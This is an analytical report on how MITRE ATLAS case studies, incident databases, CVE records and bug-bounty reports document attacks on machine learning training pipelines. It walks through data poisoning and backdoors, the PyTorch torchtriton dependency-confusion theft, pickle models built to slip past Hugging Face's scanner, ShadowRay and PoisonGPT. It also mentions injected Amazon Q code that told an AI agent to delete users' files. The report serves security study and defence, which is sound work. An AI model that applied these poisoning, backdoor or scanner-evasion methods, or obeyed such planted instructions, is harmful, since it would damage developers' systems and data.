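# MITRE ATLAS case studies, AI incident catalogs and bug-bounty reports as a record of attacks on machine learning pipelines

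## What is a training pipeline, and what kinds of record describe attacks on it?

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behavior from data. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until the model's outputs fit the training examples. The training pipeline is everything used to produce the model before it goes into use: the data, the code, the software packages the code depends on, the storage and the computers. An outsider who gets into any of these can steal what is there or change what the model learns.

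Several organizations keep public catalogs of attacks on AI systems and flaws in AI software. They include MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attack methods from the American non-profit MITRE; the AI Incident Database, a collection of harmful events; the AI Vulnerability Database, or AVID; and huntr, a platform that pays researchers who report flaws in AI software. Security teams can use these catalogs in threat modeling, which means writing a structured account of who might attack a system, how, and with what consequences, then choosing defenses based on that account. How useful the catalogs are depends first on what a single entry in each one represents.

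### One model, from data to release

A hypothetical firm trains a model to recognize crop diseases in photographs of leaves. It collects pictures from public websites and from farmers who upload their own, and it pays agronomists to label them. Much of this material comes from people the firm has never met. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners, issued *AI Data Security*, guidance on risks to data from development through operation. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), lists the data supply chain first among the guidance's three main risks, because AI systems rely on large external datasets.

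At this stage an attacker doesn't need access to the firm's computers and can simply post doctored leaf pictures where the firm will collect them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls this data poisoning, which means inserting or modifying training samples. Some attackers control the labels as well as the pictures, and others only the pictures. The aim may be to make the model useless, to make it wrong about a few chosen cases, or to plant a backdoor, a pattern that triggers a wrong answer whenever it appears. For example, a blue sticker on a leaf could make the finished model answer "healthy". An attacker may also want to read the training data, since farmers' uploads may include names and locations.

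Preprocessing scripts then throw out blurred pictures, crop and resize the rest, and write the result to a cloud storage bucket. Anyone with read access to the bucket can copy the whole dataset, and anyone with write access can swap labels after the agronomists have finished checking them. A small change to a script can do damage that is harder to notice, for instance by dropping every photograph of one disease.

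Training code consists mostly of open-source packages, with some of the firm's own code added. NIST treats control of source code as a separate attacker capability, which includes control of third-party libraries. An attacker can also insert a backdoor through the training code, particularly when a firm outsources its training. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes a real case in which attackers exploited a flaw to publish malicious versions of the Ultralytics model package, which installed hidden cryptocurrency miners. Such access could be used for more harmful purposes than mining, because code that runs on a training machine may be able to reach the data, the parameters and the keys to the storage.

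During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters, so that a run can resume after a crash. Someone who copies a late checkpoint has more or less stolen the model. Editing a checkpoint changes the model directly, which NIST calls model poisoning. Some checkpoint formats can also carry commands that run when a program opens the file. This is a form of unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from a file without checking what the file contains. Nguyen and colleagues analyzed 753 security posts by developers of AI projects and found unsafe deserialization among the most frequent problems.

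Finally, the firm puts the finished model in a registry, a service from which others can download it, such as Hugging Face or GitHub. An attacker who has the publisher's password can replace the file, and anyone else can upload a lookalike. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists several malicious model files that investigators found on Hugging Face. Many firms start from a model that somebody else has trained, so the end of one developer's pipeline is often the start of another's.

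The training pipeline has ended by the time the leaf firm builds its model into a phone app. A person who has only the app can send it photographs and read its answers. NIST calls this query access.

### Flaw, exploit, demonstration, attack

Suppose the firm opens its checkpoints with a package called leafload, also invented, which runs any command hidden in the file. That is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. An exploit is the means of using the flaw, here a checkpoint with a hidden command. If a researcher opens such a file on their own machine, or on the firm's server with the firm's permission, and the command runs, that is a demonstration. It is an attack if someone without permission uploads the file to a registry under a popular model's name, an engineer at the firm downloads and opens it, and the command copies the leaf photographs to a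 stranger's server.

These are different grades of evidence. The flaw shows that there is an opening. The demonstration shows that a skilled person can get through it, under conditions that the researcher chose and that may have been favorable. Only the attack shows that somebody had a motive, tried and succeeded. Not every attack begins with a flaw in a product. For example, a thief who finds a storage password in an employee's public code doesn't need a vulnerability in leafload or any other software.

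### What counts as a pipeline attack

From here on, a pipeline attack is one in which someone gains access to, alters or steals part of a training pipeline. Attacks that only send inputs to a deployed model do not count. For example, an intruder who copies the leaf model's checkpoints from the firm's storage bucket has carried out a pipeline attack. A competitor who sends a hundred thousand photographs through the phone app and trains an imitation on the answers has not, although the competitor may end up with much the same model. NIST calls this second method model extraction. The defenses have little in common, because preventing the first theft depends on passwords and permissions, while preventing the second depends on limiting how many queries the app will answer.

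The rule stays close to NIST's division between a training stage and a deployment stage, but it also covers attacks on the platforms that host AI systems, which NIST leaves to older cybersecurity taxonomies. Omitting these attacks from a study of pipelines would be odd, since an attacker can reach the training data with a stolen password at least as surely as with a poisoning scheme.

Some cases are harder to classify. A backdoor that depends on poisoned pictures requires the attacker to control both the training data and the picture that later triggers it. It counts as an attack on the training pipeline because the training data changed. Sending many misleading photographs through the app also counts if the firm uses users' pictures in its next round of training and the photographs change what the model learns. The same test applies to demonstrations, though they remain distinct from attacks.

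### Four kinds of record

Krawczyk and colleagues sort the public sources into three groups, which cover vulnerabilities, incidents and adversaries. Bounty platforms are a fourth group.

MITRE describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of adversaries' tactics and techniques, drawn from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams, which attack a system to test it. It also contains case studies, each of which sets out one attack or demonstration as a sequence of steps. The leafload theft would be one case study, however many steps it took, and the researcher's demonstration might be another. The collection changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and added a filter that sorts techniques by maturity.

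Each entry in the AI Incident Database describes an event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. A risk that has not yet led to an event is called an "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that two years after the database's launch, a backlog of issues had built up in the review queue.

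To decide whether an AI system was "implicated" in a harm, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Atherton and McGregor exclude, for example, a case in which a company's AI program exposed employees' data through conventional access controls, because AI was the purpose of the program but played no part in causing the exposure. They also presume against including proof-of-concept security demonstrations. Under these rules, the theft of the leaf photographs would probably have no entry in the database, even though it was an attack on a training pipeline. If the intruder had also switched labels, so that the finished model classified infected fields as healthy and farmers lost their crops, the loss would qualify.

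Vulnerability databases list flaws. The main one for software in general is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a voluntary international program that gives publicly disclosed vulnerabilities a standard identifier. The organizations authorized to issue these identifiers are often the software's suppliers. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, lists the same records and adds details such as severity scores and affected products. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced in April that it would now routinely add those details only to records it ranks as priorities.

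The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set out how to decide whether a product has one flaw or two. The main test is whether a developer could fix one without fixing the other. Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code share one identifier, so a flaw in leafload would get a single CVE even if five hundred training programs relied on it. Issuers may not refuse an identifier merely because the technology is AI, but other rules keep some pipeline problems out of the record. Issuers should not give identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, such as the leaf firm's own scripts. They also should not count it as a vulnerability if an employee opens the storage bucket to the public by changing a well-documented setting. General-purpose malicious code never counts as a vulnerability, but issuers may choose to count a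 legitimate product that somebody has made malicious.

AVID is roughly the AI equivalent of CVE for software, but its taxonomy defines vulnerabilities more broadly, covering ethics and performance as well as security. One entry describes a language model that gave a neutral sentence about where a film was shot different ratings depending on the country named.

On a bounty platform such as huntr, each record is a report that a researcher submits. Three people may find the leafload flaw in the same week and submit three reports. Some bounty providers can also issue CVE identifiers, so an accepted report may well also appear as a CVE record.

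### Why the totals do not add up

The leafload incident might produce the following records if a researcher demonstrated the flaw, three people reported it and one thief used it to copy the photographs.

| Kind of record | Example | What one entry counts | Entries from the leafload story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique knowledge base | ATLAS (case studies) | An attack or demonstration, as a sequence of steps | 2 |
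| Incident database | AI Incident Database | A harmful or nearly harmful event | 0 |
| Vulnerability database | CVE | A flaw | 1 |
| Bounty platform | huntr | A submitted report | 3 |

The sum is six, but there was only one flaw and one attack. The sum can also be too low, since a poisoned package that reached a thousand firms might appear as one case study and one CVE.

Differences in scale make the problem worse. Abdullahi (2026) reported in November, in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, that the year's CVE disclosures had passed that figure. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a count of 1,366 incidents in the entire AI Incident Database as of March 2026. If the two were combined, about 99 percent of the total would be software flaws, most of which presumably have nothing to do with AI.

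The choice of unit matters even within one catalog. Those 1,366 incidents were based on 5,499 reports, about four each. A report in this database is a source document such as a news article, so counting reports measures publicity as much as harm. On huntr, "report" means a researcher's submission, and in AVID it means a concrete instance that may belong to a broader vulnerability.

Krawczyk and colleagues mention a study that documented 89 "real-world" attack scenarios drawn from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. Such a combined figure is sound only if its compilers counted the entries in both catalogs in the same unit, removed events that appear in both, and decided how to treat the ATLAS demonstrations, which are not real-world attacks in the ordinary sense. A percentage calculated within a single catalog avoids most of these problems because its numerator and denominator count the same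 kind of entry.

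## How does MITRE ATLAS turn an attack into a case study?

ATLAS case studies describe the steps of an attack in a vocabulary that MITRE built for ATT&CK, a catalog of how intruders behave on ordinary computer networks. MITRE began adapting that vocabulary to machine learning in 2020.

### From a matrix to more than 60 case studies

In October 2020 MITRE and Microsoft released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of methods for attacking machine learning systems. Eleven other organizations helped, including IBM, Nvidia, Airbus and the University of Toronto. Microsoft's announcement, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), cites a survey of 28 businesses, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The matrix followed ATT&CK's layout so that analysts would not have to learn a new framework. Microsoft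 and MITRE filled it with attacker behavior they had vetted as effective against production systems.

Mikel Rodriguez, who led machine learning research at MITRE, argued in an interview MITRE published that analysts should start from real threats, because people who try to imagine every possible weakness never get anywhere. However, three of the earliest case studies describe tests by Microsoft's and MITRE's own red teams rather than attacks by adversaries.

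MITRE relaunched the project in June 2021 as ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, with its own website. ATLAS then had 13 case studies, according to the release notes, MITRE's *June 2021* (2021). MITRE added two more that October. By September 2025 there were 33, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). The identifiers in the July 2026 release of the site's data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), run from AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0067, which makes 68 case studies if MITRE has withdrawn none. The collection took more than four years to grow by 20 case studies, then roughly doubled in ten months. MITRE updates it monthly, so the total has probably risen since July.

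The list of techniques also grew, from 30 in June 2021 to 66 in September 2025. MITRE revises old entries too, including some from 2020 that it changed in March 2026. Anyone who counts case studies by technique should therefore name the release, because the same attack may be encoded differently a year later.

### Tactics, techniques and steps

A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given moment, and a technique is how they do it. The July 2026 data has 16 tactics, 14 of which have a counterpart in ATT&CK, such as Initial Access (getting in), Collection (gathering what is worth taking) and Exfiltration (getting it out). The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers reaching a model, from sending it queries to reading its parameters. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practice on or poisoning the target.

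Some techniques have sub-techniques, whose numbers add a suffix to the technique's number. AML.T0010, supply chain compromise, is the most useful family for a study of training pipelines. MITRE applies AML.T0010.001 to tampered software, AML.T0010.002 to tampered data and AML.T0010.003 to tampered models.

Each procedure step applies this vocabulary to an event. It names one technique and one tactic, describes what the attacker did in a sentence or a few paragraphs, and points to the next step. The tactic is needed because one technique can serve several purposes. Fooling a model is Defense Evasion in the entry on Palo Alto Networks researchers who got malicious traffic past a detector. It is Initial Access in the entry on two fraudsters in China who got past a tax office's face recognition, and Impact in the entry on Berkeley researchers who made Google Translate produce wrong words.

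A case study can include steps that did not happen. One concerns Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, whose misconfigured server let a security researcher into a private code repository. Two of its four steps describe what the researcher did. The other two describe how an adversary could then have downloaded the training data and corrupted future releases. Both kinds of step have the same format and differ only in their wording, so a program that counts steps would record four actions instead of two.

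### The fields of an entry

Around the steps sits a short form. Besides a name and a description, it has these fields:

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Incident or Exercise | Incident |
| Actor | Who carried out the attack or demonstration | 4chan users |
| Target | The system, product or group attacked | Microsoft's Tay chatbot |
| Reporter | Who made the event known | Microsoft |
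| Date | When it happened, to the day, month or year | March 23, 2016 |
| References | Public sources | Microsoft's blog post and three others |

MITRE assigns the type Incident to case studies that it treats as real events, and Exercise to demonstrations by researchers or red teams. The Tay entry is an Incident because Twitter users taught the chatbot abusive language through the conversations it learned from. PoisonGPT is an Exercise in which researchers at the company Mithril Security edited an open language model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from the original's. Strangers could have downloaded the model, but the researchers uploaded it to show that the trick worked. A few labels are harder to defend. For example, the Clearview AI entry is an Incident, although the intruder was a security researcher.

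Exercises usually have no reporter, presumably because the people who ran them published the results themselves. For an Incident, the reporter's word can be the only evidence a reader has. The entry on the poisoning of VirusTotal, a service where security companies share malware samples, has no references, only the word of McAfee's research team, which noticed a large number of near-identical ransomware samples from an unknown uploader. McAfee's account may well be accurate, but the entry gives outsiders no source to check it against.

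When MITRE knows only the year of an attack, the file stores the date as January 1 and marks the precision as "Year" in a separate field. Software that ignores the precision field will show a false cluster of attacks on January 1, 2020.

A case study has no field for the number of victims, the cost, or the part of the training pipeline that the attacker reached. Readers have to work out from the steps and the description whether an attack touched data, code or storage.

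### Technique maturity

Since September 2025, MITRE has also graded the evidence behind each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red team exercise or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

The grade applies to the technique, not the case study. The definition of Realized requires only one real use, so the grade doesn't show how common a technique is. A technique and its sub-techniques can also have different grades. Acquiring public AI artifacts (datasets, models, configuration files) is graded Realized, but the sub-technique for acquiring datasets is graded only Demonstrated. A security team that filters for Realized techniques therefore can't assume that attackers have used every version of them.

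ATT&CK does not need such a scale because its guidance for contributors, MITRE ATT&CK's *Contribute*, excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory proofs of concept, and behavior known only from red team exercises. That policy would exclude techniques graded Feasible or Demonstrated. MITRE thus requires much less evidence for attacks on AI than for attacks on ordinary networks. This is defensible because the field is young and waiting for real victims would leave many techniques out, but readers who know ATT&CK may assume that every technique in ATLAS has been used against a real victim.

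### A worked entry: the PyTorch nightly compromise

PyTorch is one of the most widely used open-source packages for training models. Besides stable versions, its developers publish a "nightly" build with the latest changes. In December 2022 the nightly build for Linux depended on a smaller package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted in its own package index. PyPI, the main public index for Python software, had no package of that name, so anyone could register one there.

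A stranger uploaded a package named torchtriton to PyPI, the same name as a package on PyTorch's own index. Python's installer, pip, can search an additional index alongside PyPI, but it doesn't tie a package to a particular index. When it finds several candidates with the same name, it picks one. PyTorch (2022) explained that PyPI took precedence over its own index, so pip installed the stranger's package. In this attack, called dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a package under a name that the victim's software already requests, without having to break into any system.

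NVD's *CVE-2018-20225* describes the mechanism a little differently. On this account, when a user adds an extra index, pip installs the candidate with the highest version number and gives PyPI no special priority. If the real package is version 2 and an attacker uploads version 9 to PyPI, pip installs the attacker's package. The practical result is the same, since the attacker chooses the version number.

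The CVE record is marked "disputed" on the ground that pip is working as intended. Users had asked publicly for a way to rank indexes, and the ATLAS entry cites their request. One participant in a Python forum thread, *How to handle Security blocking PyPi.org*, said the maintainers had no fundamental objection, but the request stayed open because nobody had yet proposed a design that answered all the questions and managed the transition, and the maintainers were "burned out on the subject".

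The false package contained a program that first recorded the machine's name, the user's name, the working directory, the addresses of its name servers and its environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys. It then read two system files, the user's Git configuration, the first 1,000 files in the home directory and everything in the folder that holds SSH keys, which people use to log in to other machines. It skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more. It sent the data out disguised as encrypted DNS queries, the lookups computers use to find one another's addresses.

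A trained model's checkpoint or an image dataset would nearly always exceed the size limit, but the thief could still take a key to the bucket where the checkpoint is stored. For a firm that trained models on an affected machine, the main danger was therefore a later intrusion using stolen credentials.

However, the program ran only when someone's code imported triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. Installing the package was therefore not enough to lose data. The ATLAS description omits this condition, so a reader could think that every installation between December 25 and December 30 led to stolen data.

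PyTorch learned of the malicious package at about 4:40 p.m. GMT on Friday, December 30. Its developers removed torchtriton as a dependency and replaced it with pytorch-triton. They registered a dummy package under the new name on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack, withdrew the nightly builds that depended on torchtriton, and asked PyPI's security team to delete the malicious version and give them ownership of the torchtriton name. They also gave users a command for checking their machines and advised those affected to uninstall the packages immediately. The attack did not affect users of stable versions.

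In ATLAS this is case study AML.CS0015, "Compromised PyTorch Dependency Chain". The type is Incident, the actor "Unknown", and both target and reporter are PyTorch. The date is December 25, 2022, and the references are PyTorch's statement and an analysis by the news site BleepingComputer. MITRE divided the attack into three steps:

| Step | Tactic | Technique | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial Access | AML.T0010.001, supply chain compromise through software | The attacker put a false torchtriton on PyPI, and pip installed it |
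| 2 | Collection | AML.T0037, gathering data from the local machine | The package read system details, files and keys |
| 3 | Exfiltration | AML.T0025, sending data out over a network | The package uploaded everything through DNS queries |

The encoding is accurate but rather thin. It has no Execution step, where the import condition would belong. Naming PyTorch as the target is reasonable because the attacker abused PyTorch's dependency, but the stolen files belonged to PyTorch's users. An analyst who searched the target field for attacks on companies that train models would miss this one.

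The actor field also hides a dispute over whether the upload was legitimate research. Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project* reports that the uploader claimed to be a legitimate researcher investigating dependency confusion. Security specialists quoted in SC Magazine's *Popular machine learning framework PyTorch compromised with malicious dependency* objected to the uploader's methods. Tzachi Zornstain of the security company Checkmarx said that taking SSH keys and environment variables from other people's machines was unacceptable for a researcher. Yotam Perkal of Rezilion, another security company, accepted that the motive was not malicious, since the uploader had reported the problem, but thought that the test crossed an ethical line. "Incident" still seems the right label, because private files were taken from people's machines without the owners' permission,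 whatever the uploader intended.

The entry's creation date, February 3, 2022, cannot be right because it falls almost eleven months before the attack. The two preceding case studies have the same creation date, but MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) had listed both as new four months earlier. Perhaps MITRE gave those two the date when it moved its data to a new repository, and somebody later copied it into this entry along with the template. Creation dates are therefore a poor measure of how quickly MITRE records an attack, and release notes are safer.

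### How an entry gets in

MITRE and Microsoft asked for outside contributions from the start. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft and MITRE release framework to help fend off adversarial AI attacks*, researchers in 2020 could use the code-sharing site GitHub to submit studies of exploits against systems in the main commercial clouds or built into devices. The ATLAS website later accepted uploaded files. It checks each file against a schema, which specifies the fields and formats a case study must have, according to the documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*. This check can detect a missing date but can't tell whether a date is correct, so people still have to judge whether an attack took place and whether it deserves an entry. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has since built new forms for proposing case studies, techniques and mitigations, but do not give the criteria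 for accepting a proposal.

Much of the recent growth comes from a smaller group of contributors. In June 2024 MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded research center, began working with member companies to extend ATLAS through a project called Secure AI. Cunningham and Dotter thank sixteen of these companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Lloyds, Siemens and Verizon, and credit the project with helping to add more than 20 case studies and more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) gives a few examples of what members contributed. Verizon pointed to a user who kept posting ways around chatbots' safety rules, and the bank Standard Chartered pointed to the danger that attackers could strip the safeguards from models whose parameters they can edit.

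Contributors sometimes also appear in the catalog as actors. An entry from July 2026 describes Microsoft researchers who got a coding assistant's automated workflow to reveal a secret key, and another describes work that involved Fujitsu's European research arm. Companies that study attacks can readily supply case studies from their own work, which affects what the catalog leaves out.

Until late 2025 MITRE updated ATLAS about once every three months, with some gaps of half a year or more. It then moved to a monthly schedule, but new entries can still describe older work. Of the last five case studies in the July 2026 data, one concerns research published less than two months earlier, and the other four describe demonstrations that were ten to thirteen months old.

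The Secure AI project helped set up rapid-response reports for urgent cases. MITRE's work on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks without constant supervision, gives an idea of the method. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team matched several incidents to ATLAS techniques, drew the attack paths and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on.

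### Reports that stay private

In the fall of 2024, MITRE opened a separate channel, AI Incident Sharing, for companies that may not want a public case study about a model or dataset they have lost. Anyone can submit a report through a public website. MITRE then considers the submitter's organization for membership in a group of trusted contributors, who receive anonymized data about other organizations' incidents.

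Colter and colleagues consider it vital to report the AI artifacts affected, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the attack. MITRE built the reports on STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging information about threats, so that security software can read them. Christina Liaghati, who manages MITRE's work on trustworthy and secure AI, explained in IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024) that the form has few required fields, to make reporting easy, and that MITRE removes identifying details so that companies need not fear for their reputations. Both choices make the reports less detailed, so an analyst may be unable to tell whether a report concerns an attack already in the public catalog.

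In its launch announcement, MITRE (2024) compared the scheme to two others it runs, the CVE list and a program for sharing aviation safety data. The comparison with CVE is loose, because the CVE list is public, while the AI incident data goes to members. The announcement mentions no public archive of reports. Some of what MITRE learns may still reach the public through ATLAS, since one stated aim of Secure AI was to expand ATLAS through incident sharing (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems*, 2024).

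If the leaf-disease firm reported the theft of its checkpoint, a bank or a hospital group in the scheme might soon hear how the thief got in, without learning the firm's name. Everybody else would wait for a case study that might never appear. If it did, readers could not tell from its fields that it had begun as a confidential report.

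## Which recorded attacks reached a training pipeline, and what happened in them?

The public ATLAS collection contains six Incidents in which an outsider got into part of a training pipeline or tampered with it. Three of them, on the Tay chatbot, VirusTotal and Clearview AI, are among the oldest entries. They already appear among the eleven case studies on Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, a copy of a page from the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix.

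| Incident | Part reached | Way in | Who reported it | Did a trained model change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Training data | Messages to a public chatbot | Microsoft | Its behavior did |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Training data | Uploads to a public service | McAfee | Unknown |
| Clearview AI, 2020 | Code, then storage | An account that anyone could open | Researchers at spiderSilk | No evidence |
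| PyTorch nightly build, 2022 | Code | A false package on a public index | PyTorch | No evidence |
| ShadowRay, from 2023 | Computers | Jobs sent to clusters without a password | Oligo Security | No evidence |
| Malicious models on Hugging Face, 2025 | Storage | Uploads to a public registry | ReversingLabs | No evidence |

The outsiders sent messages, uploaded files, registered an unclaimed package name, opened an account on a misconfigured server or submitted jobs to machines that required no authentication. None of the six attacks began with a stolen password.

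Two other Incidents come close, but neither was an attack on a training pipeline. In July 2025 someone used an overly broad access token to add code to Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The code told an AI agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped it, but a syntax error kept it from running. The attack affected the product's code, but not anything Amazon used to train a model. The second Incident was model extraction. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had sent about 16 million queries to its Claude models through some 24,000 accounts and trained their own models on the answers.

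### Training data: Tay and VirusTotal

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, in March 2016. Tay used its conversations as training data, so anyone with a Twitter account could contribute to that data. According to MITRE ATLAS, users coordinated to send Tay racist and abusive messages, partly using a "repeat after me" command that made it repeat whatever they wrote. Tay soon produced similar language in conversations with people who had not provoked it. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours and apologized.

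Some of Tay's posts are therefore not evidence of learning, since a program can repeat a sentence on command without changing its parameters. The unprompted abuse is better evidence, because something from the earlier conversations must have persisted. MITRE attributes this abuse to training on a skewed dataset, but a program that only stored users' phrases and reused them later could have behaved in much the same way. MITRE doesn't give enough detail about how or when Microsoft updated the model to show which of these happened.

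Even so, Tay is the only one of the six cases with a documented change in a model's behavior. Tay learned while it was in public use, so the damage appeared within hours and Microsoft could respond. But a firm that gathers leaf photographs for a year before training on them would not notice any damage until its next model was finished, and by then it might struggle to work out which photographs had caused it.

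The VirusTotal case is much less certain. In 2020 McAfee's Advanced Threat Research team noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files for money. Many samples had reached VirusTotal within a short time, and they were suspiciously similar. Their text strings were equivalent, their code was 74 to 98 percent similar, and they all had the same compile time, which is when source code was turned into a working program. McAfee found that someone had put a real ransomware sample through metame, a free tool that rewrites a program's instructions so that each copy looks different.

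The rewriting broke many of the copies, though MITRE is inconsistent about how many. It writes in its summary that some variants would not run, but in its description of the last step that most of them failed. Several security vendors still began to classify the files as part of the ransomware family.

MITRE concludes that the samples poisoned the dataset that the vendors' models learn from. The uploads changed a shared collection, but the vendors' verdicts do not show that any model learned from the change. A detector trained months earlier would probably also have recognized a broken copy that closely resembled the original. If a detector trained on the new samples gave different answers from one trained without them, that would be evidence of successful poisoning. MITRE names no vendor, model or date of retraining, and the entry has no references.

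The uploader's purpose is unknown too. Someone testing which variants would evade the detectors might have uploaded much the same files. The case is good evidence that a stranger can put manufactured samples into a collection that security companies share, but not that doing so damages their models.

### Code and storage: Clearview AI and Hugging Face

Clearview AI makes a tool that police and others use to match a face against publicly available photographs. It kept its source code in a password-protected repository, but a misconfigured server let anyone register an account. A researcher at spiderSilk, a security company, registered and got into the repository. TechCrunch reported this in April 2020.

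Clearview AI's repository contained working credentials that were more sensitive than the code itself, including keys to the company's cloud storage buckets. The researcher used those keys to find about 70,000 video samples, finished and unreleased versions of the company's apps, and access tokens for Slack, its internal messaging service. The mistake in protecting the code had therefore exposed the storage too, which is a common danger when developers write keys directly into their programs. Because of this overlap, any division of pipeline attacks into "code" and "storage" is rather approximate.

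MITRE also warns that someone with access to the training data could have made the deployed model misidentify whomever they chose. The entry does not establish that the conditions for this attack were met. The videos or other files in the buckets would have had to be training data, the keys would have had to permit writing as well as reading, and Clearview AI would have had to train a new model on the altered files without noticing the changes. The researcher had access to private material, but there is no evidence that anyone changed the data or a model.

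In the PyTorch compromise, the false package copied files from users' machines, and again nobody has shown that it altered a model.

In the Hugging Face case, the security company ReversingLabs found malware in two models on the site in early 2025. Both models were saved in pickle, a Python format that can contain commands, which the computer runs in order as it reads the file. The malware made the victim's machine open a reverse shell, a connection to the attacker's machine that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's.

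Hugging Face scans uploads for such commands with a program called Picklescan, which missed both files. The uploader appears to have deliberately corrupted the part of each file that followed the malicious command. Picklescan needed to be able to rebuild the whole object and could not, so it raised no alarm. Loading either file on a victim's machine would also have failed, but only after the command had run. Hugging Face removed the models and changed Picklescan to catch this trick, although MITRE ATLAS cautions that other malicious pickle files may still get through.

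Of the six cases, this one provides the weakest evidence of harm. The attacker uploaded two models to a registry, which anyone can do, and MITRE identifies no developer who downloaded either one. The files did not imitate popular models. An attacker targeting strangers would normally give them a reason to download the files, so the uploads may have been a trial. The case does show that someone outside a research demonstration had found a way past the registry's scanner.

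### Computers: ShadowRay

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads a computing job over many machines, which together are called a cluster. Each machine is a node. Developers use Ray to train large models, adjust them and run them for customers. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, has named Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among its users.

Developers submit programs to a Ray cluster through its Jobs API, which runs them. For years the API didn't check who sent them, so anyone who could reach port 8265, where Ray's control panel listens, could run any program on the cluster. In March 2024, Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* reported that attackers had been doing so for at least seven months.

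Attackers first submitted a job that made the machine look up an address under their control. From the lookup, they learned that their command had worked and where the machine was. They received these signals through a free public service, so they didn't have to set up a server that defenders might recognize. They then opened reverse shells, tried to gain administrator rights and installed cryptocurrency miners. One miner ran under an account ranked 148th of 3,216 in its mining pool.

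Oligo Security found hundreds of compromised clusters in medicine, video analysis, education and other fields. The machines held passwords to production databases, private SSH keys, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack, the payment company Stripe and Hugging Face. Some of the Hugging Face tokens would have let an intruder overwrite a company's published models. The job history on some machines showed that attackers had read the file where Linux stores passwords in scrambled (hashed) form.

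Many of the steps that MITRE ATLAS lists for this attack are only possibilities. It says the attackers "could" have collected models and data, and that the Hugging Face tokens "could" have let them replace models. The researchers observed exposed credentials, running workloads, reverse shells and mining software. They also said an intruder could have infected models during training, but they reported no altered model and no evidence that anyone had tried to make one. Mining is enough to explain the intruders' behavior, and cryptocurrency miners have no use for corrupted models. But companies might not have noticed subtle changes to their models, so the lack of a known case is fairly weak evidence that there were none.

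It is also unclear how many of the clusters were training models. One of the examples that Oligo Security published shows a model answering a customer's query, which is deployment. Attackers who searched for open Ray ports would have found both training and deployment clusters, and had little reason to distinguish between them.

MITRE reports the campaign's best-known figure, that researchers valued the compromised machines at nearly $1 billion. Oligo Security is less definite, saying that the estimate covers machines and computing power that "might have been" compromised. It also put the annual price of a single machine on Amazon's cloud at up to $858,480. At that price, $1 billion would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. The figure measures the equipment within the attackers' reach, not victims' losses. Oligo Security sells products that detect this type of attack, so it had a commercial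 reason to stress the scale, but it also published the addresses and mining pools involved so that others could check for the same intruders.

MITRE ATT&CK's separate entry for the campaign, *ShadowRay*, dates it from September 2023 to March 2024. The end date is the month in which Oligo Security published its findings, and attackers continued to exploit Ray long afterward.

### Was it a vulnerability?

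In late 2023 the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the missing check on the Jobs API, which Anyscale declined to treat as a flaw.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) called the reported problems bugs rather than vulnerabilities. It did not accept that the Jobs API's lack of authentication was even a bug, and TechTarget quotes its explanation that this was "a long-standing design decision". Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run code that people send it, so running such code cannot be a defect. Ray's documentation told users to keep clusters on a protected network and to admit only trusted programs. In Anyscale's view, a company that put a cluster on the open internet was therefore at fault.

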